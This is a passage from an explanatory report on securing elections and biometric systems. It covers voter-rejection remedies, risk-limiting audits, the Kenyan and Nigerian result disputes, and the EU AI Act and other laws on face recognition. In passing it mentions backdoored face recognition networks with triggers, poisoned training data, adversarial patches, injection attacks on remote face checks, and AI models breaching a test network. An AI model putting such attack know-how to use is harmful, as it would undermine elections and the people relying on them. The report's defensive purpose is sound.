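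A station-wide failure needs different treatment. Uganda's kits had failed in two earlier elections, yet staff waited for hours under regulations that threatened them with prison for going ahead without the machines. A commission can announce beforehand that if no spare device arrives within, say, an hour, voting will start on paper in front of party agents, and that lost time will be added at the end of the day. It should automatically audit every station that switches to paper, comparing its turnout with that of neighbouring stations. These measures reduce what an attacker gains from a breakdown in either kind of district.

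### Remedies for a rejected voter

| Remedy | Benefit to the voter | How someone could abuse it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second biometric | Most rejected people vote within minutes | An impostor gets two chances to match | Dearer devices and longer queues |
| Witnessed manual check | The person votes the same day | Officials and agents approve people who aren't there | Needs trained agents from rival parties |
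| Provisional ballot | The vote counts if a later check confirms the voter | Officials reject or lose ballots from chosen areas | Slower results and staff time |
| Published counts of failed matches | None that day, but makes later redress possible | The operator publishes false counts | Very little |

In a witnessed check, the presiding officer and agents of rival parties compare the voter with the photograph in the register and sign a form. Human judgement has its own biases. In England's 2023 local elections, polling clerks were more likely to reject photo ID from disabled people and people from ethnic minorities, according to a parliamentary group's report cited by Privacy International. The method also depends on rival agents being present. In Uganda, the Human Rights Commission found that smaller parties had few or no agents in many areas, and Wine alleged that his agents had been abducted.

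A voter whose eligibility can't be confirmed at the polling station can cast a provisional ballot. The voter marks the ballot, and an official seals it in an envelope with the voter's details on the outside. Staff count it only after confirming that the person was eligible and hadn't already voted. United States federal law has required a version of this since 2002. To protect secrecy, staff should separate the ballots from the envelopes and count them together for a whole district, because if a station had only one provisional ballot, counting it separately would reveal how that person voted. Checking 20,000 voters at ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours of work, spread across the country. If the winner's lead is larger than the number of provisional ballots, the commission can declare the result without waiting for these checks.

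Publishing the number of failures at each station makes either method harder to abuse. With 500 voters per station, the 20 million voters above fill 40,000 stations, and 20,000 failures average 0.5 per station. If failures were independent and equally likely everywhere, only about seven stations would have five or more by chance, few enough for the commission to investigate them all. An attacker who stayed below five could add at most four false votes per station, so adding 10,000 would take accomplices in at least 2,500 stations. Real failures do cluster, for example in a village of elderly farmers, so a high count should lead to an investigation rather than cancellation of the result. Party agents should sign the count at closing time, since the operator could otherwise change it later.

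The best arrangement is probably a second biometric for everyone, a witnessed check at polling stations where agents of at least two rival parties are present, and a provisional ballot at other stations. Nigeria's rule for people accused of impersonation already follows the principle that an official should record a doubt about identity and let the person vote.

### Voting by phone in Bihar

In municipal elections in June 2025, the Indian state of Bihar let some people vote through an Android app that checked their faces. The scheme was meant for people who would struggle to reach a polling station, such as elderly and disabled voters, pregnant women and migrant workers.

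Because no official is watching, the app is open to the same injection attacks as other remote identity checks. If an attacker had pictures of 10,000 app users and could get past the other checks, such as possession of the voter's phone, a 1% success rate would give him 100 votes, which could decide a municipal seat. Even a perfect match does not show that the vote was free, since a relative can hold the phone in front of a grandmother's face and then choose the candidate himself. Estonia, where people vote online with a digital identity card rather than a face scan, reduces this danger by letting them replace an online vote later.

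Remote voting makes the fallback easier for some people. If the app rejects someone who can travel, he can vote at a polling station instead, so the operator can set a stricter threshold with less risk of disenfranchising eligible voters. The station must be able to confirm that he hasn't already voted, and to cancel a vote that an impostor has cast in his name without revealing whom it was for. Bedridden voters and migrants a thousand kilometres away, the very people the scheme was designed for, can't use that fallback. They would need a home visit from an official or a postal ballot.

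## Results that can be checked without trusting the machines

A voter who passes the identity check still depends on an accurate count, and software often both counts the ballots and reports the total. An election authority should try to secure every scanner, server and network link, but it can't prove to a losing candidate that it succeeded. AI models have already broken into a hardened test network for less than $200 a run. Keeping evidence outside the software is safer, because people can then find and correct a wrong result even if every machine fails.

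### What software independence means

Rivest and Wack (2006) named this idea in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*. It means that if a hidden fault in the software changes who wins, people can still find evidence of the change. In the journal version of the same title, Rivest (2008) suggests a test. If someone who secretly replaced any of the software with their own could change the winner without leaving evidence, the system depends on its software.

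A paperless touchscreen machine fails this test because the only record of each vote is the one its software wrote, so a recount repeats the same numbers. A scanner that reads hand-marked paper ballots passes because people can count the ballots themselves. A touchscreen that prints the voter's choices also passes if enough voters check the printout.

Rivest explains why testing voting machines is no substitute for results that can be checked independently. Officials can cast test votes on election day, but malicious code can behave properly until an accomplice in the booth gives it a signal, much as a backdoored face recognition network works normally until its trigger appears. Officials can also confirm that a machine is running the certified software, but that software may contain errors.

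He also distinguishes two forms of software independence. In the strong form, officials can use the surviving evidence to correct a wrong outcome. In the weak form, they can detect the error but have to hold the election again. Anyone who would gain from a second election could exploit the weak form.

Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, point out that the definition doesn't specify what people must trust instead of the software, and that a method of detection has to be legal and practical. Paper ballots don't help much if no court will let anyone examine them. Jamroga and colleagues also want to limit false alarms, which are common. In October 2026 Stella Parton, a sister of the singer Dolly Parton, said that a voting machine in Nashville had recorded her choice wrongly three times. Tennessee officials found no evidence of deliberate vote switching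 and concluded that she had probably kept touching the wrong part of the screen, according to Nissenbaum (2026), in *Dolly Parton's sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote*. One such complaint isn't enough to tell a faulty machine from a voter's mistake, but many complaints about the same machine would be a good reason to withdraw it.

### Where a total can change

Counting machines have a poor security record. State-funded studies in California and Ohio found serious weaknesses in them in 2007. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) reports that people with little or no knowledge of election systems broke into a wide range of American voting machines at the DEF CON hacking conferences in 2017 and 2018. They had physical access to the machines, which a remote attacker would not have. But an attacker can also change the total after the count.

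| Where | What an attacker could do | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner | Credit votes to the wrong candidate | A hand count of randomly drawn ballots |
| Transmission from the polling station | Swap or alter the station's result | Copies of the signed form held by party agents |
| Central tally | Replace some stations' figures | Published forms, which anyone can add up |
| Results website | Show false totals on election night | The signed forms and the formal declaration |
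| Device that accredits voters | Report too many or too few voters | A paper register marked as each person votes |

On the last row, Rivest argues that an electronic poll book, the device that checks voters in, depends on its software unless it makes a paper record at the time. Under Nigeria's rule against surplus votes, a device that reported one voter too few could void an honest result. The 2026 Act mentions a marked copy of the register, which would expose the error if officials marked it for every voter.

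### Checking a count with 600 ballots

A full hand count of the paper ballots would settle who won, but it is slow and expensive. A risk-limiting audit examines randomly drawn ballots, stops early if they support the reported result strongly enough, and otherwise continues to a full hand count. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a 5% limit, if the declared winner really lost, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to the full count that would show it. This is different from a 5% chance that the declared winner is the wrong one.

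The best-known method for such an audit is BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) introduced in a paper of that name. It needs nothing from the counting machines except the reported result. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, set out the procedure, which is simple enough for observers to follow with a pocket calculator. For two candidates who reportedly won 55% and 45% of the vote, a margin of ten points, it works like this:

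1. Set a running score *T* to 1, and let *s* be the winner's reported share, here 0.55.
2. Draw a ballot at random from all those cast, and read it by eye.
3. If it is a vote for the reported winner, multiply *T* by 2*s* = 1.1. If it is a vote for the loser, multiply *T* by 2(1 − *s*) = 0.9.
4. Confirm the result if *T* has reached 1/α, where α is the risk limit. For a limit of 5%, that is 20. Otherwise draw another ballot.

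| Ballot drawn | Calculation | Score *T* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner | 1 × 1.1 | 1.100 |
| Winner | 1.100 × 1.1 | 1.210 |
| Loser | 1.210 × 0.9 | 1.089 |
| Winner | 1.089 × 1.1 | 1.198 |
| Loser | 1.198 × 0.9 | 1.078 |

The threshold of 20 limits the risk to at most 1 in 20. In a tied election, half the ballots multiply the score *T* by 1.1 and half multiply it by 0.9. The average factor is exactly 1, so *T* behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the reported winner actually lost, the average factor is below 1 and the chance is smaller still.

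If the reported result is right, *T* tends to grow. With a margin *m*, the two factors are 1 + *m* and 1 − *m*, and the logarithm of *T* rises by about *m*²/2 per ballot on average. The expected number of ballots is therefore about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{m^2/2} = \frac{2\ln 20}{0.1^2} \approx 600$$

As a check, a sample of 600 that splits 330 to 270, exactly as reported, gives a score of 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰ ≈ 20.2, just enough to stop.

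The number of ballots cast doesn't appear in the formula, so an audit needs to sample about 600 ballots whether one million people voted or 50 million. The margin matters far more, and halving it quadruples the sample needed. This is because both factors move closer to 1, so each sampled ballot provides less evidence, and the winner's surplus in the sample is also halved.

| Margin | Expected ballots at a 5% risk limit |
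| --- | --- |
| 20% | 150 |
| 10% | 600 |
| 5% | 2,400 |
| 2% | 15,000 |
| 1% | 60,000 |
| 0.5% | 240,000 |

These figures are averages, and Ottoboni and colleagues warn that a first sample of the expected size is enough only slightly more than half the time. For a 90% chance of finishing in one round, officials should draw two to four times as many ballots. The formula is also unreliable when the sample is a large share of all the ballots. With 100,000 ballots and a margin of 1%, officials may as well count every ballot. Most contests need smaller samples. Across 255 state contests in US presidential elections from 1992 to 2008, Lindeman and colleagues calculated a median expected sample of 307 ballots.

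For close contests, a comparison audit needs a much smaller sample. Auditors compare each drawn ballot with the machine's own record of that ballot, so as the margin *m* shrinks, the sample grows in proportion to 1/*m* instead of 1/*m*². At a margin of 1%, about 1,200 ballots are enough, according to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026). But the right ballot can be hard to find. Scanners at polling stations deliberately leave the ballots in random order to keep each person's vote secret, so staff might have to search half a box for one ballot.

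Auditors who check an election by sampling paper ballots need to know how many ballots are in each box, so that every ballot has the same chance of selection. They can't rely on the machines for these numbers. Fuller and colleagues note that if the numbers are off by about as much as the margin, the audit's guarantee can fail. In their model, counting the boxes' contents takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large US states with moderate margins. They propose weighing or measuring the stacks, comparing the rough figures with the machines' counts, and then counting a random selection of boxes exactly. For a ballot-polling audit in California with a 3% margin, the model predicts a 27-fold saving.

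Ottoboni and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each ballot a fixed chance of selection, such as 1%, at the polling station on election night. A 1% rate would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the 2016 presidential result in 42 American states, with an average of about ten ballots per precinct. Sampling at the polling station also reaches the ballots before anyone can tamper with them in transit or storage, but it gives an unfamiliar task to poll workers who have been working since dawn.

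Nobody should be able to predict which ballots an audit will draw. Colorado rolls a ten-sided die 20 times in public and uses the digits to start a published random number program, so observers can reproduce the selection. The rolls have to come after the ballot order is fixed, or an insider could put genuine ballots in the places the program will pick.

### Kenya in 2017 and 2022

In Kenya, polling station officials record their results on a paper form called Form 34A, and the law requires them to send a scan to the tallying centres. In August 2017 the electoral commission, IEBC, declared Uhuru Kenyatta president with 8,203,290 votes to Raila Odinga's 6,762,224. Odinga claimed in court that hackers had altered the results.

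On 28 August 2017, the Supreme Court of Kenya ordered the electoral commission, IEBC, to open its systems to scrutiny. IEBC withheld its server logs and the servers that held the scanned forms, according to the judgment quoted by hbriefs. The judges called the order "a golden opportunity" for IEBC to disprove the hacking claim. Nation's *How IEBC lost Supreme Court battle against Raila Odinga* reports that, because IEBC refused, the judges accepted that either someone had broken into the system and interfered with the data or the commission's own people were at fault. The Supreme Court of Kenya (2017) annulled the election on 1 September for failing to conform with the constitution and the Elections Act.

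The judges drew their conclusion from a refusal, but the refusal doesn't prove that anyone hacked the servers. Kenyatta may well have won the most votes. His lead was 9.6% of the two men's combined total, so a BRAVO audit at a 5% risk limit would have needed about 650 ballots on average, drawn from boxes all over the country. The audit might not have saved the election, because the court ruled on whether the process was lawful as well as on the numbers. But it would have given direct evidence of who got more votes, which server logs can't provide.

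In 2022 Odinga lost again, this time to William Ruto, and again alleged that someone had intercepted the forms and changed them. The commission had put scans of the Forms 34A on a public website, so anyone could download them and add up the totals. The court's registrar compared the original forms from the contested stations with the scans and with certified copies, and they were identical, ITWeb Africa reports. The original forms also had watermarks, tiny printed text and features visible only under ultraviolet light, which helped answer claims of forgery, according to Nation's *Judges*. The court found no credible evidence of interference with the uploads, The Standard reports, and upheld the result.

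According to The Standard's *Supreme battle*, the registrar reported that IEBC had still not provided everything the court had ordered. A similar failure in 2017 had been disastrous for IEBC, but this time the polling station forms were public, so less depended on the servers.

The forms can show that nobody changed a station's figures after the officials signed them, but not that the officials counted correctly. Only the ballots can show that. Contested stations aren't a random sample, so checking their ballots gives no risk limit for the country as a whole.

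### Nigeria's failed uploads and the paper rule

Nigerian officials also count by hand at the polling unit and write the result on Form EC8A. Shortly before the 2023 election, INEC (2023) explained that officials would carry the signed form to a collation centre and also send the result electronically. If anyone disputed the paper result at the centre, the electronic version would settle the matter.

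On election day, presidential results failed to upload to IReV, INEC's public results portal. The failure didn't change any paper form, but it removed the quick public comparison that INEC had promised, just when the losing parties most wanted it. They went to court and lost, and judges held that a failed upload doesn't by itself invalidate an election, according to PLAC's *Electronic Transmission of Election Results in Nigeria* (2026). Channels TV reports that the 2022 Electoral Act let INEC decide how to transmit results, and that the portal appeared only in INEC's own regulations and guidelines.

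The 2026 Act makes the upload compulsory. The presiding officer must sign and stamp the form, then send the result to IReV. Wilful failure carries a fine of at least 500,000 naira, at least six months in prison, or both. If a communications failure makes transmission impossible, the signed paper form remains the primary source for the result. In a dispute, the officials who add up the results must check the original form against the accreditation data and whatever the polling unit transmitted.

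Giving priority to paper is sensible, because otherwise an attacker could cancel votes by jamming a phone network. But it also gives anyone who plans to swap a form in transit a reason to claim that the network was down. The Act doesn't set a standard of evidence for challenging such a claim, as an analysis in The Guardian Nigeria points out. INEC could narrow this gap before January by requiring devices to save a photograph of the signed form and upload it as soon as they find a signal. It could also list the units that reported a failure, so that parties could compare their agents' copies of those units' forms first. A missing upload would deserve a closer look if the town had good coverage and neighbouring units had no trouble.

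### AI decisions before the count

An audit of counted ballots does not check whether other ballots were wrongly excluded, and election offices increasingly use software to help decide which ballots to count. Some American offices use it to compare the signature on a postal ballot's envelope with one on file. Like a fingerprint check, this comparison wrongly rejects some genuine voters, and an insider could make it stricter in chosen counties. A risk-limiting audit would still confirm the reported winner, because the rejected envelopes are not part of the count. The software should therefore only accept signatures or refer them to trained staff, and voters should get a chance to confirm their identity before anyone rejects their ballot.

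Officials use similar software to look for people who have died or moved, so they can remove them from the register. Private groups use it too, because most American states let individuals challenge other people's registrations. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) describes EagleAI, a tool that compares the register with sources such as online obituaries, property records and prison data, then lets users prepare challenge forms in a few clicks. According to one demonstration, it can also store the forms so activists can file them on the last permitted day. At least one county in Georgia had approved the tool for maintaining its own list.

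The Brennan Center campaigns for voting rights and is openly hostile to these groups in its brief, which calls EagleAI only "seemingly" driven by AI. A handful of activists had already used ordinary data matching to challenge nearly 100,000 registrations in Georgia around the 2022 election. Automation changes the balance of effort between filing challenges and checking them. If a clerk needs 15 minutes to check each challenge, 100,000 of them take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about a dozen people. Current language models could also write a different explanation for each challenge, which would make a bulk filing harder to recognise.

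Voter registers contain outdated entries, and outsiders sometimes find them before officials do. But a match between two databases is only a reason to investigate, because different people can share a name and date of birth, and a student or soldier may have a second address. Election offices can require evidence about each person, close the period for challenges well before voting starts, and let anyone whose case is still open cast a provisional ballot.

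### What an audit can't repair

Ineligible ballots are as far beyond an audit's reach as missing voters. Once an impostor's ballot is in the box, nobody can pick it out, because secrecy requires that it look like all the others. Officials can only ask whether there were enough such errors to matter. If they wrongly excluded *R* people and let in *I* ineligible ballots, the worst case is that everyone excluded would have voted for the loser and every ineligible ballot went to the winner. The winner is still safe if his lead *L* in votes is large enough:

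$$R + I < L$$

If 15,000 people were turned away and 10,000 ineligible ballots were counted, these errors could not have changed the winner of a race decided by 40,000 votes, but they might have if the lead was 20,000. With the smaller lead, a recount would not resolve the doubt, and a court may have to order a new vote in the affected places. The calculation requires honest estimates of both numbers, which is another reason to publish how many voters the machines reject at each station.

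Broken custody is worse because it may leave no number to estimate. If someone could have opened the ballot boxes overnight, the audit may accurately confirm a result that the intruder put there. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) argues that paper systems in general give convincing evidence only if the paper is complete and intact. Lindeman and Stark warn that without good evidence that nobody altered, added or removed ballots, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". They recommend first doing a compliance audit to check whether officials followed the procedures for protecting the ballots. This means checking seal numbers and storage records, and comparing the number of ballots in each box with the number of people who voted. If a box fails these checks, auditors shouldn't treat its contents as evidence of how people voted, even if they match the reported total.

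## Legal duties of security and oversight

Most safeguards for elections and biometric systems are optional unless a law requires them. Without such a law, an election office can skip a risk-limiting audit, and a police force can keep its watchlist log to itself instead of sending it to a court. Some laws bind the company that makes a system and others bind the agency that uses it, but few give outsiders the right to inspect the system.

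### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans some uses, imposes security and oversight duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, and leaves most others unregulated. The high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by searching a database. The Act bans police from doing this live in public places, with some exceptions.

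The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, including police face recognition, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates from 2 August 2028.

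One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A maker that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. Without those standards, a maker of remote biometric identification systems can't certify itself and needs an outside assessor. For systems that police will use, that assessor is a public authority.

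### Attacks and logs

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act contains the main security duty. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers must prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to fool the model, and attacks on confidentiality. This covers a backdoor in a downloaded neural network and a shirt with a pattern designed to fool the model, and probably a silicone mask worn to deceive face recognition.

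The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks, whereas NIST limits the success rate of presentation attacks to 7%. Makers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, which buyers receive but the public may never see.

The words "unauthorised third parties" also exclude the operator. A police chief who puts a journalist on a watchlist is neither unauthorised in the technical sense nor a third party, so a system that carries out the order exactly as given complies with Article 15(5). A clerk who sells access is harder to classify because he has a valid login but no permission to use it that way.

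Accidents fall under Article 15(4), which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unexpected outputs. An operator may not be able to tell them apart, because a run of missed matches could come from bad light or from someone wearing an adversarial patch. Article 15(4) also requires makers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Such a loop can make a stored face template drift towards an attacker's face, although the wording suggests the drafters had accidental bias in mind.

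Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to each match, and who verified the result. The agency using the system must keep the logs for at least six months. In Buenos Aires, a record of the database searched would have helped the judge. But Article 12 doesn't require the log to include the reason for a search, or to use a hash chain with an outside copy, which would reveal deletions. The log also only has to keep inputs that produced a match, so a search that finds nobody leaves little trace.

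### Live recognition by police

Article 5 bans police from using live remote identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and the victims of certain serious crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate or identify suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists. A member state must first pass a law allowing these uses.

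Each use needs prior approval from a court or an independent administrative authority, according to the text of Article 5 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. According to the same recital, nobody should suffer an adverse legal decision based solely on the system's output.

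The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban on real-time biometric identification applies only when every condition is met. If a shop runs the search, or the police search the previous day's recordings, the system is high-risk but not banned. Zulehner (2024), in a Stanford working paper, concludes that the ban's limited scope and broad exemptions make it less strict than it first appears.

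Searches of recordings also have some limits. Article 26(10) requires police to request approval within 48 hours when they search for a particular suspect or convicted person, unless they are making the first identification of a possible suspect from evidence linked to the crime. They must also report their use of these systems every year. The definition of live recognition includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by holding the video back for a minute. But a protester identified from a recording the next morning loses nearly as much privacy as one identified on the spot.

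### Does a voter-checking device escape?

The AI Act's list of high-risk systems, Annex III, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples from which readers can infer how the Act would apply to polling station equipment.

| Use | Likely class |
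| --- | --- |
| A device compares a voter's finger with the one record he claims | Not high-risk |
| A device searches the station's whole list for a voter who steps up to it | Probably not high-risk |
| The same device also checks each voter against a police list | Probably high-risk |
| A camera on the wall identifies people in the queue | High-risk, or banned if police use it live without an exception |
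| Software scans and counts ballots | Not high-risk |

The device in the first row could be exempt either as verification or as identification that is not remote. The draft describes verification as a comparison with data on the person's own card or phone, or in an encrypted database to which only that person holds the key. Many voter-checking devices don't fit this description because they hold everyone's records and give the voter no key. They would still be exempt, because the voter knowingly presents himself to the sensor and the identification is therefore not remote. The draft applies the same reasoning to a face scanner that compares people at a power plant's entrance with a whole database of permitted staff.

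The elections entry in Annex III doesn't cover devices that check voters' identity either. It covers systems intended to influence an election's result or how people vote, which isn't the purpose of an identity check, even if its errors change the result. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to ballot counting.

The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that verification is likely to have only a minor impact on fundamental rights. That is reasonable for unlocking a phone, where a rejected user types a code, but a voter whom the machine rejects at closing time can lose the fundamental right to vote in that election. The exclusion is still useful because it keeps the high-risk duties from applying to every phone with a face scanner. The Commission could keep it for phones and add voter checks to Annex III, which it can amend within limits.

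Few Europeans would notice the difference today. *Sensitive Personal Data, Biometrics and the Registration and Authentication of Voters* (Bennett, 2023) found that biometric voter checks were still rare in Europe, where 86% of states build their electoral registers from population and civil records. The gap matters more if countries that do use these checks copy the European Act, because they would adopt an exclusion written for phones and border gates.

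### Data protection and the Council of Europe's guidelines

A voter-checking device in the EU would fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which treats biometric data used to identify someone as especially sensitive. The election authority would have to assess the risks beforehand, secure the data, and report most breaches to the regulator within 72 hours. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects, which arguably prevents a device from turning a voter away without a human decision. The regulation doesn't set a maximum false non-match rate.

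The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the protection of individuals* (2024) come closer to filling that gap. They advise states to introduce automated biometrics for voters only if existing methods have demonstrably failed, and to set minimum accuracy standards in law, including false positive and false negative rates. They also advise election authorities to consult the data protection regulator before deployment, not to use pictures from social media or video surveillance to register or check voters, and never to give biometric data to parties or candidates.

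The guidelines are unusually strict about suppliers. Under them, companies should waive commercial confidentiality and make their technology "fully auditable", and the authority should publish the procurement documents. Privacy International's *Protecting personal data during elections* argues that outsourcing public tasks is far riskier in elections, particularly when voting can't take place without a company's product. Nigerian campaigners who have asked for audits of BVAS could cite the guidelines' auditability standard.

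The Council of Europe also suggests testing security measures "under a false name", which presumably means sending someone to try to get past the checks. This would be an inexpensive way to find out whether clerks inspect fingers as required.

But the guidelines are advice, with no penalty for ignoring them. Bennett's paper also explains that good rules on data would not be enough, because biometrics can stop people from registering twice but have no direct effect on vote buying, intimidation or miscounting by officials, and a well-run biometric check can even make a manipulated election look fair.

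### Makers of readers and cameras

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software whether or not it contains AI, including the fingerprint readers that the AI Act leaves out. From 11 December 2027, makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. They must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. This would address cheap cameras that stay in use long after their updates stop, but only for new purchases.

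The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and they cover products already on the market. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send more details within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

Biometric readers and home security cameras are on the Act's list of important products, so their makers need an outside assessment unless they follow official standards. A street camera sold to a city probably isn't on the list, so its maker could assess it without outside review, even though a city's cameras can reveal far more than one household's.

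The Cyber Resilience Act places duties on manufacturers, not operators. A city that gives every technician the same password, or leaves the control panel open to the internet, can defeat the manufacturer's security measures without breaking this law.

### China, Britain and the United States

China's measures on face recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. They restrict the storage of face images and forbid organisations to make face recognition the only way to verify someone if another method would serve the same purpose. This amounts to a right to an alternative, which the AI Act doesn't give. The measures require encryption, access control and intrusion detection, and an organisation must register with the authorities once it holds face data on 100,000 people. The measures don't apply to research or to training algorithms, the stage at which an attacker would plant a backdoor. Cameras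 in public places must be necessary for public security, but the measures don't require a court to approve police searches. The police are also among the authorities that enforce the measures.

Police in England and Wales use live face recognition without a law written for it. They rely on their general powers, data protection and equality law, and official guidance. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. From December 2025 to February 2026 the Home Office consulted on a new law that would set conditions for police use and create a single oversight body.

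The United States has no general federal law on police face recognition. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects and ensure human oversight, though an agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements. State laws vary widely. Washington State requires public agencies to publish a report on any face recognition service they use, and makes vendors allow independent tests of their software. Illinois lets people sue companies for $1,000 or $5,000 over misuse of biometric data, but exempts government bodies.

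| Rules | Who must test | Who may inspect | What they must report | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | The maker, with an outside assessor if standards are missing | National market authorities | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; states decide whether public bodies pay |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker, with an outside assessor for some products | National market authorities | Exploited flaws, within 24 hours | Fines up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
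| China's measures | The user assesses the impact beforehand | Internet regulator and police | Holding 100,000 people's face data | Company fines up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover; superiors correct state bodies |
| Police in England and Wales | The force | Data protection regulator | Most data breaches, within 72 hours | Regulator's orders or fines, and court rulings |
| US federal agencies | The agency | Mainly the agency's own officials | A public list of AI uses | The agency must stop using the system, unless it has a waiver |
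| Washington State | The agency, while vendors allow outside tests | Independent testers | A public accountability report | Court challenges |
| Council of Europe guidelines | The maker, continually | Data protection regulator and auditors | Serious data breaches | No penalty |

The legal duties are weakest on inspection. Washington's outside testers can measure the software's errors, but they can't see whom a police force has searched for. Fines are a poor deterrent for a public body because one part of the state pays another.

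### Can people catch a machine's mistakes?

Nearly all these rules rely on human review. The most specific, Article 14(5) of the AI Act, prohibits anyone from acting on a remote identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it (European Commission, *Article 14*). The rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The agencies that do this work are the main users of such systems, so the exception could cover most of the searches for which the rule matters.

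Experiments suggest that untrained reviewers are poor at this task. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of candidates that software had picked from a large passport database. They made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better. The task is hard because the software has already discarded everyone who looks clearly different, leaving only lookalikes.

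People also defer to an answer they have already seen. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Labelling a pair as the same person or different people shifted the volunteers' judgements towards the label, by about the same amount whether they believed the label came from a computer or a person.

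Street trials produced similar problems. When Fussey and Murray (2019) observed live face recognition by London's Metropolitan Police, officers considered 42 alerts and rejected 16 as not credible. They stopped 22 people, 14 of whom were not the person on the watchlist. The software has improved greatly since then. The force reported that 10 of roughly 2,000 alerts were false in the year to September 2025, when it scanned more than three million faces.

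More accurate software makes human review harder in one respect. If 199 of every 200 alerts are right, an officer who accepts every alert will nearly always be correct and will have little practice at spotting the wrong ones. An insider who plants a false record on the watchlist benefits when officers accept alerts out of habit.

A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose that each wrongly confirms a share *p* of false alerts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both confirm a false alert is

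$$P(\text{both confirm}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

If each reviewer wrongly confirms a false alert with probability *p* = 20%, two independent reviewers would let through 4 of every 100 false alerts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would let through 12, and at a correlation of 1 they would let through 20, the same as one reviewer alone. Requiring both to confirm an alert also loses some genuine matches. If each independently confirms 90% of true alerts, both confirm only 81%.

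The AI Act doesn't ensure that the two reviewers are independent of each other. Its preamble, in the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. Two officers in the same office could satisfy the rule, even if the junior one rarely contradicts the senior one.

Each reviewer should compare the pictures without seeing the score or the other reviewer's answer, so that their judgements are independent. At least one should work for an organisation that gains nothing from an arrest. Reviewers also need the power to reject a match without justifying it to the officer who wants the stop. Real false alerts are now too rare to measure how often reviewers catch them, but a supervisor can mix known false matches into the real alerts and count how many are caught. If a team wrongly confirmed 40 of 200 planted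 matches, its true error rate would probably be between 15% and 26%.

Evidence gathered after a face recognition match also has to be independent of it. If the software suggests a suspect because he resembles the culprit, a witness may pick him from a line-up for the same reason. In a 2024 settlement over a wrongful arrest, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

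### Secure live recognition or ban it?

Gikay, in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*, argues against a complete ban on police use of live biometric recognition. Those who would rather secure the technology than ban it can cite recent figures from London, which weaken the old objection that it mostly stops the wrong people. Police can use it to look for a missing child or a man who has threatened to kill someone. Courts can approve the watchlist, outside reviewers can check the matches, and an ombudsman can hold a copy of the log.

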